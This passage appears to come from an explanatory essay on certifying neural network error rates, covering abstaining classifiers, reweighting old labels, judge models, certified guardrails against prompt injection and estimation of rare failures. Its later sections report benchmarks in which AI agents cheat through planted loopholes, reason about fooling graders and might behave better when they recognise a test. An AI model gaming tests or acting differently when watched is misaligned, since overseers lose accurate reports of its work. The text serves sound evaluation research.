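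| | Error rate without a guard | Error rate on accepted digits | Share of digits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 4% | 0% | 93% |
| Second office | 35% | 0% | 63% |

(The second row assumes that the other six images keep their relative frequencies.) The guard handles the change in the inputs by sending more digits to a clerk, who must read 37% of the digits at the second office instead of 7%. The lower error rate is real because the clerk reads the discarded digits, whereas discarding hard inputs in an ordinary test makes a network look better than it is.

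A guard might also catch inputs that had probability zero in the test. If it rejected 90% of the new inputs in the earlier example, they could add only about 1 percentage point to the error rate instead of 10. But nobody can measure the rejection rate for a kind of input nobody has seen, and density validators sometimes readily accept unfamiliar images. The guard is useless against a changed specification, because the inputs look the same as before.

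### Certifying a network that may abstain

A network can also abstain when its own confidence is low, which engineers call selective prediction. A program scores each input, and the network answers only if the score reaches a threshold. To certify a fixed threshold, testers draw fresh inputs, label only the accepted ones, and apply the exact binomial limit to the errors among them. They can estimate the share of inputs accepted without any labels.

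Such a test may fail even when the network is good enough. *Available Guardrails* gives an example in which the accepted answers must be at least 90% right, at 95% confidence, and the true error rate on them is 5%. The test needs 179 accepted inputs to have an 80% chance of passing. If the same guarantee has to hold for each of 50 groups at once, each group needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407, because the error rate is so close to the 10% limit.

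Testers usually want the most lenient threshold that passes, since it accepts the most inputs. They can find it without a large correction for trying several:

1. Before seeing the test labels, they list the thresholds from strict to lenient.
2. They test the strictest one, then the next, and stop at the first failure.
3. They install the last threshold that passed.

The procedure can approve a threshold with too high an error rate only if it passes the first such threshold on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. With J groups, testers use δ/J for each group.

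*Available Guardrails* applied this procedure to four kinds of system. The table gives the average share of inputs that a single certified gate accepted.

| System | Right without abstaining | Accepted if 80% must be right | Accepted if 90% must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing software tools | 83% | 79% | 17% |
| Moderation of online comments | 89% | 100% | 97% |
| Classification of skin lesions | 86% | 100% | 52% |
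| Film recommendations | 76% | 65% | 32% |

The comment moderator and the lesion classifier have similar accuracy, but at the 90% target the moderator's gate accepts almost twice as many inputs. A gate can accept many inputs only if its score separates right answers from wrong ones, and overall accuracy does not measure this.

An auditor may instead want to show that no threshold would make a system good enough. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, consider a vendor who claims that some rule from an agreed list accepts at least a share c of inputs with an acceptable error rate. A rule may accept up to J separate ranges of the score. The auditor has to test every rule and can reject the claim only if all of them fail.

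This needs no correction for the length of the list. If the claim is true, some particular rule works, and the auditor goes wrong only if that rule fails its own test. But a long list makes a false claim harder to refute, because some bad rule may look good by luck. If every rule misses the required error rate by at least h, the number of labelled inputs grows roughly as:

J × (1 − c) / (c × h²)

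This leaves out constants and logarithms, and it holds for small h and large J. Halving h quadruples the number. A vendor who promises to accept 90% of inputs has little freedom in choosing what to reject, so refuting the claim takes fewer inputs than when the promise is 50%. In simulations, the number of extra inputs needed for four ranges instead of one was 4.4 times smaller at 90% than at 50%. An audit that fails to refute the claim does not certify any rule. Cieślak and Czyżewski also exclude changes in the distribution, so a gate that passes on D may fail on D′, or the reverse.

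### Reusing old labels after a known change

If developers know how the frequencies have changed, they can turn old labelled inputs into a test for the new distribution, D′. Park and colleagues do this by rejection sampling. Each old input's weight is its new probability divided by its old one. They keep each input with probability equal to its weight divided by M, the largest weight, and the inputs they keep are a random sample from D′.

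When the scanner moves to the second office, the closed 4 has a weight of 15, the short-topped 7 a weight of 6.67, and the other images a weight of 0.68 each if their relative frequencies stay the same. From 1,500 labelled digits, the program would keep, on average, all 15 closed fours, 20 of the 45 short-topped sevens and 65 of the other 1,440 images. The network is wrong on 35 of these 100, so its error rate at the second office is 35%, a figure obtained without the clerks there labelling any digits.

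The drawback is that only about one labelled input in M remains. The no-failure test for ε = 0.01 needs 299 inputs, so with M = 15 it would take about 4,500 old inputs.

Park and colleagues use the sample to certify prediction sets. The network returns every label whose score reaches a threshold, rather than a single label, and the set counts as correct if it contains the right label. A set of all the labels is always correct but useless, so the size of the sets matters, just as the share of inputs accepted by a guard does. Across nine changes to image datasets, their method kept the error rate within the required 10%, while earlier methods did not.

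The weights usually have to be estimated from unlabelled samples of old and new inputs, so Park and colleagues calculate a range for each weight and use the worst case within the ranges. *Available Guardrails* shows what can happen without this precaution, using a classifier that sorts requests to an assistant, with a target of 90% accuracy on accepted requests.

| Change and response | Right among accepted requests | Share accepted |
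|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope, old threshold | 75.3% | not given |
| Same change, exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Same change, estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% severity of a change in which answers are right, new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |

With estimated weights, the system accepted more requests but missed the target. In the last row, the experimenters turned some confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests, so all the weights are 1 and reweighting has no effect. Only new labels help in this case, and at 10% severity the procedure could not certify any threshold even with them.

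### Monitoring when labels are late or missing

When nobody knows in advance how the inputs will change, developers can label a random sample of the inputs the network receives in use and track the error rate. Detecting even a large relative change, such as a doubling from 1% to 2%, takes time. A single check at 95% confidence needs about 900 labels for an 80% chance of detecting that doubling. If people label 5% of inputs, the network will have answered about 18,000 by then and got about 360 wrong.

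*Available Guardrails* tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and looked for changes at 40 checkpoints. When the correctness of 2.5% of answers changed, the monitor had detected the change only 11.3% of the time after 2,000 probes. Repeated checks make detection harder because the monitor has to require stronger evidence at each one to avoid false alarms.

Some labels arrive late whatever the developers do. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only after months or years, and until then every loan it approves depends on the old evidence. If the network processes 1,000 applications a day and outcomes take a year, it will process 365,000 before the first outcomes from a new period arrive.

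A program can still compare new inputs with old ones without labels, but many changes are harmless. If the second office had received more plain sevens and fewer single-stroke ones, the distribution would have changed without affecting the number of errors. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses pretrained models, most of which work on tables of data, to test detectors meant to react only to harmful changes. Its 14 datasets include patients from another hospital and bank customers before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. The study decides which changes count as harmful by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the measured fall in accuracy, so it needs labels to judge the detectors.

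Other methods estimate the new accuracy itself from the network's confidence, its agreement with other networks, or how often it gives each answer. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes these methods as rules of thumb that become less reliable as the inputs change, because the evidence comes from the network being assessed. It adds a second, more general model as an independent source of evidence. This probably helps when the two models make different mistakes, but models often make the same ones.

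A method that uses only the images and the network's answers cannot give an upper limit on the error rate without further assumptions. The network receives the same images and returns the same answers at both offices, but its error rate is 4% at the first office and 1% at the one where the short-topped grid means 1. The method must therefore give the same estimate for both. To tell the offices apart, someone has to ask the people who filled in the forms what they meant.

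## Does the condition apply to large language models?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text, called the prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the output is complete. The model's parameters are fixed during use, like a digit classifier's, so it also has an error rate. But almost any text can be a prompt, many different outputs may be acceptable, and the model may answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time.

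### Which prompts are valid?

A digit classifier has no acceptable output for a picture of a shoe, but a chatbot can usually respond acceptably to a strange prompt, for example by asking what a garbled message means or declining to help with a crime. If S(i) contains at least one output for practically every text, then V, the set of valid inputs, includes practically every text. The condition's requirements then depend almost entirely on the input distribution D.

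Developers can still define a narrower set of valid inputs, V, for a narrow product. A bank might limit its chatbot to questions about accounts and pass everything else to its staff. Researchers sometimes use artificial sets. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, drew prompts from eight exactly specified distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters and fragments of Python code ending in a colon. This makes the probabilities well defined, but few users send such prompts. For a general assistant, the only practical choice seems to be the operational profile, which is whatever people send, including attacks.

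D also depends partly on the model. Later prompts in a conversation contain the model's earlier replies, and an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) reads files and results that its own actions produced. Testers can deal with this by counting a whole conversation or task as one use. The input i is then the situation at the start, and the output o is everything the model does afterwards.

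### Behaviour documents as specifications

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers publish documents, often called constitutions or model specifications, that describe how their models should behave. These are partial specifications. They rule out some outputs, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and leave other choices to judgement, such as how frankly to criticise a user's poem.

A document can also contradict itself. Suppose it requires the model to respect adults' choices and to protect their health, and a user asks for a plan for a two-week fast. If the first principle rules out refusing and the second rules out helping, S(i) is empty, so no model can be correct on that input. A principle with two reasonable readings produces two specifications, and a model may meet the condition under one but not the other.

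*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such faults by generating scenarios in which a model must choose between two legitimate principles. Leading models behaved very differently in more than 70,000 of these scenarios. Strong disagreement was a good predictor of a fault in the documents, such as a direct contradiction or an ambiguous principle. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that the problems appeared even among models trained on the same document. It also cites a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues on how much discretion vague principles leave to the people and programs that rank outputs during training.

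The scenarios were designed to set principles against each other, so the figure of 70,000 does not show how often ordinary prompts involve these faults. That frequency matters because no model could have an error rate below 1% if S(i) were empty for 1% of the prompts users send. Developers can avoid this by stating which principle takes priority, or by naming a panel whose reading of the document counts as correct.

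### The condition for sampled text

For open-ended text, a grader takes the place of the equals sign. The grader G is a person or program that reads the prompt and the output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The condition becomes:

Pr(G(i, o) = 1) ≥ 1 − ε, where i is a random prompt from D and o is an output that the model samples for i

This probability covers both the choice of prompt and the model's random draws. Let r(i) be the probability that the model gives an unacceptable output to prompt i. The error rate is the average of r(i) over D, and models with the same average can behave differently. Suppose model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have an error rate of 1%. Someone who keeps sending model A the same prompt will eventually get an unacceptable output, whereas model B's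 outputs for one prompt are either all unacceptable or all acceptable.

The binomial limit still holds if testers draw the prompts at random and sample one output for each. But outputs from a single prompt, no matter how many, give a limit on r(i) for that prompt only. Ten outputs for each of 30 prompts count as between 30 and 300 independent tests, depending on how similar the results for each prompt are.

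Testers can remove the model's own randomness by setting its temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token. The result then applies only to that setting.

### When another model is the grader

A simple program can grade some outputs, for example by checking a number or running tests on code. Grading essays, advice and long agent runs requires a reader who understands them. Human readers are slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model, called a judge.

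A judge's mistakes affect the result as wrong labels do, so the measured error rate can be off by as much as the judge's own error rate. Testers can be more precise if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Let a be the share of bad outputs that it accepts, b the share of good outputs that it rejects, and r the true error rate. The measured error rate is then:

m = (1 − a) × r + b × (1 − r)

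Solving for r gives r = (m − b) / (1 − a − b). If the judge rejects 3% of outputs, with a = 20% and b = 1%, the true error rate is 0.02/0.79, or about 2.5%. The formula is less useful for rare failures. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the same judge would reject about 1.1% of outputs, and more than nine in ten of those would be good. Even a small error in b would then make the estimate unreliable, so people would have to check the rejected outputs.

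AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a model to look for cheating in long records of agents' reasoning and actions. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases the monitor missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had found. AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. This is reasonable as long as the missed cases outnumber the remaining false alarms.

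Developers usually validate a judge by showing that it agrees with people. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a good judge should also keep its verdict when an edit changes only style, and change its verdict when a small edit changes the right answer. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go further than the evidence. One edit took a claim that a method "may" improve performance in one river basin and extended it to all basins. Another replaced "may" improve with "substantially and consistently" improves. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right verdict.

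Chen and colleagues set the judges to keep their verdicts on at least 90% of style edits. The judges kept them on 94.5% of those edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They detected edits that broadened a claim better than edits that made it more confident.

Existing collections of human verdicts may not reveal this weakness. Chen and colleagues built simple programs that use only surface features such as length, and these reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections. Guessing between two replies would match half the labels. Surface features therefore do not explain every verdict, but a judge can get some of its agreement with humans from them without assessing the content.

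However, the 31.9% is not a value for 1 − a, because the edits were deliberately small and so produced cases close to the border between acceptable and unacceptable claims. A judge could fail on most of these and still be right about nearly all ordinary outputs. The judge's errors matter more when developers train a model to produce outputs that the judge accepts, because training may push outputs towards the cases that the judge gets wrong.

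Testers can validate a judge for a particular bound by having people check a random sample of the outputs it accepted from the model under test. If people find no bad outputs in a sample of 299, testers can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all accepted outputs are bad. If the judge rejects 2% of outputs, the model's true error rate is then at most about 3%, even if every rejection was justified.

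### Guardrails with a certified miss rate

A guardrail is a filter that blocks or allows texts going into or out of a language model. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) made guardrails from general-purpose models by changing only the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model. They wanted a system prompt that with 90% confidence lets through at most a share α of attacks, while blocking as few harmless texts as possible.

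Their simpler method works as follows:

1. A program writes 20 candidate system prompts, using only the training data.
2. It runs each candidate on a separate set of labelled attacks and calculates the exact binomial limit on the share missed, corrected for testing 20 candidates.
3. It keeps the candidates whose limit is at most α, and installs the one that allows the most harmless texts.

Because all 20 candidates may fail, a second method rewrites the system prompts in rounds, using feedback from the certification set. Reusing the set like this would normally invalidate the limits, so the program releases only coarse results and stops when a fixed allowance runs out. The methods were compared in 12 tests on prompt injection, in which attackers try to insert their own instructions into the model's input. The simpler method found a certifiable system prompt in 8 tests, and the second method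 found one in all 12. Whenever either method certified a system prompt, the share of attacks missed on fresh test data was within the target.

A strict target can lead to more harmless texts being blocked. On one dataset with GPT-4o mini, an ordinary system prompt missed 60% of attacks and allowed 90% of harmless texts. With α = 0.10, the second method missed 2% of attacks but allowed only 58% of harmless texts. With α = 0.30, it missed 20% of attacks and allowed 86% of harmless texts.

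The certificate's probability is over attacks alone, because the judge runs at temperature zero. If 1% of prompts were attacks and the guardrail missed at most 10% of them, attacks would get through on at most 0.1% of prompts. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate the certificate, and that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. They did test attackers who could make up to 100 attempts each, and the strictest guardrail let no more than 7% of them succeed. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 87% of attackers would have succeeded within 100 attempts, so the failures must have been concentrated in a few attacks.

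### Estimating rare failures

Language models answer billions of prompts a day. A failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures per billion prompts, yet a test of a few thousand prompts would probably find none. Several groups have tried to estimate such rates without waiting for the failures to occur.

Wu and Hilton studied a probability over prompts only. They used small models with one, two or four layers at temperature zero, and estimated how often a random prompt makes a chosen token the most probable one. To find the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and distribution. They chose tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. (At the bottom of this range the "true" rate rests on about four occurrences, so it is itself quite uncertain.)

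Importance sampling was the more accurate approach. It searches for prompts that produce the token, then corrects for how much more common the search makes them. For example, if 1% of the prompts in the search produce the token, and each of these is 100,000 times as common in the search as in D, the estimated rate is 0.01/100,000, or one in 10 million.

The other approach works without finding a prompt that produces the token. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, splits each activation into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of them would produce the token. It assumes that the two parts vary independently. The approach was less accurate here, but Wu and Hilton think similar ones could work where searching is infeasible. For example,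 nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest tokens and so gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which would be unknown in practice. The recombining method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu propose splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be the last of six stages, each reached 10% of the time from the one before. Their method was often less biased, but it depends on a fitted model of the activations. They suggest that an overestimate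 may be preferable when missing a danger would be catastrophic. None of these estimates is an upper limit with a stated confidence, so none can show that the condition holds.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) considered both probabilities. For each prompt, they measured the chance that the model's sampled output shows a certain behaviour, which is r(i) for that behaviour, and then studied how the highest of these chances grow as the number of prompts increases. They assume that the logarithm of the highest chance follows a power law, fit this law to the ten highest values in a small test, and extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts.

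For example, suppose the chance is at least 10⁻⁶ for the top 1% of prompts and at least 10⁻⁴ for the top 0.1%. Making the group ten times smaller multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, two more tenfold reductions give exponents of about −2.67 and −1.78. The worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore forecast to produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst of 1,000.

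Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to cause a failure. For specific harmful answers, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all prompts, which can be high even if each prompt is fairly safe.

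These forecasts are useful for deciding where to look, but they assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They also assume that the worst cases follow the trend of the less severe ones, which would be false for a model that misbehaved only after a very rare cue.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fixed a single prompt and studied the probability over outputs. They say Jones and colleagues ignore this randomness, but r(i) is a probability over sampled outputs. A language model assigns an exact probability to every continuation, so a program can explore the tree of possible outputs and add up the probabilities of the branches that the grader rejects. Even if the program explores only part of the tree, the total is a guaranteed lower bound on the failure rate under the same sampling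 settings, whereas bounds from random testing hold only at some level of confidence.

The upper limit on the probability of failure still comes from ordinary sampling. In one experiment with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the lower limit was about 4 in 10 million and the upper limit was 5.2%, more than 100,000 times as high. The method can therefore prove that a model sometimes fails on a prompt, but not that it fails rarely. The grader in that experiment searched only for listed words, so the guarantee covers those words, not harm in general.

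Developers also want examples of rare failures to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing typical examples of a chosen behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline that samples outputs until the behaviour has occurred often enough, then trains the model on those cases. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, collecting each case takes about a million samples.

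### One model, several error rates

In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI agents' behaviour. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, it covered 25 scenarios and measured how often agents cheated by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

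Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, measured cheating with different tasks. They gave agents difficult assignments that called for honest work and left a way to cheat within reach, such as a file containing the answer. The score is the average over ten categories of task, including a measure of how far a model shifts its estimates to please the user. Some models appear in both tests:

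| Model | Gray Swan | *CheatBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is far ahead on both tests, so they measure something about the models. But the rates differ, and the other two models rank in the opposite order. Opus 5.5's score also varies widely within *CheatBench*, from 62% in mathematical research to zero in five other categories, including software engineering. The overall score of 11% gives each category equal weight, so 62% would be a better guide for a user who only needed mathematics. Small details of a task can matter too. Changing one sentence in a chess task, so that agents had to show their ability against "other players" instead of the best chess programs, sharply reduced cheating.

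Neither figure is an error rate for ordinary use, because many tasks in D offer no opportunity to cheat, and an agent can fail without cheating. Phan and colleagues say that a low score shows only that an agent "did not take the opportunities we planted". Even a low rate can matter if opportunities are common. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents "meet chances like these many times a day". An agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8% per opportunity would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

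### Error bars on benchmark scores

A benchmark score needs an error bar, which shows how much it could vary by chance. For a score p from n independent runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's results from 475 runs of each model on cybersecurity tasks:

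| Model | Runs with cheating | 95% interval if the runs are independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.0% to 17.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.6% to 15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.5% to 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.5% to 11.7% |

Chance could easily explain the differences between the three GPT models. The 5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is about 2.4 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce if all runs were independent. But runs on the same task tend to turn out alike. If the 475 runs were five attempts at each of 95 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts, they would give only as much information as about 158 independent runs. The intervals would be 1.7 times as wide, and chance could explain this gap as well. If both models attempted the same tasks, testers could compare them task by task, which usually gives a smaller error.

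More runs reduce only the uncertainty about the tasks in the test. Suppose a model always cheats in some of Gray Swan's scenarios and never in the others. Repeating all 25 scenarios a thousand times would give the same score, but a new set of 25 could give a very different one. For a score near 60%, the standard error for new scenarios would be about 10 points. In that extreme case, the 12-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would be weak evidence of which model cheats more in general. This calculation also assumes the scenarios are a random sample, but people designed them for a purpose.

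### Models that recognise a test

Error bars from tests apply to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A language model may be able to recognise tests, since test tasks often look artificial. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of runs that it recognises as tests and in 20% of all others, and it recognises 90% of tests. Its measured rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, but its rate in ordinary use would be 20%. More test runs would narrow the error bars around 2.9% without moving the estimate closer to 20%.

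*CheatBench* offers some evidence against the idea that models behave well whenever they suspect a test. Agents that wrote that the task might be testing their honesty did not cheat less often than others. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, then opened the file in its next action. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and the tasks that arouse suspicion may also be the most tempting to cheat on.

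Phan and colleagues made a more direct comparison by adding either "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit one's own work to the prompt. Both additions hint that someone may be checking. They could reduce cheating substantially, although Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when reminded to submit its own work. A test with such a reminder may therefore underestimate cheating in ordinary use, where few people would include one.

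MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents also explicitly reason about how to fool the grader. The grader may therefore accept a larger share of these agents' bad outputs than of the bad outputs on which testers evaluated it.

Wu and Hilton discuss the extreme case of a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. They suggest a distribution of prompts so broad that it gives every possible real prompt at least a tiny probability. Testers would estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under that distribution, without imitating real use exactly. This would require reliable estimates of extremely small probabilities for long outputs, but estimating such probabilities is difficult with existing methods even for single tokens from small models.

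A simpler approach is to grade a random sample of real conversations. The prompts come from D and contain nothing that marks them as a test. Jones and colleagues also suggest using their forecasts while a model is in use, to warn developers as it gets closer to a dangerous output. The grader may lack information that only the user has, such as whether the advice worked. Developers also have to release the model to at least some users to collect the sample, so this approach cannot show in advance that a new model is safe enough to release.
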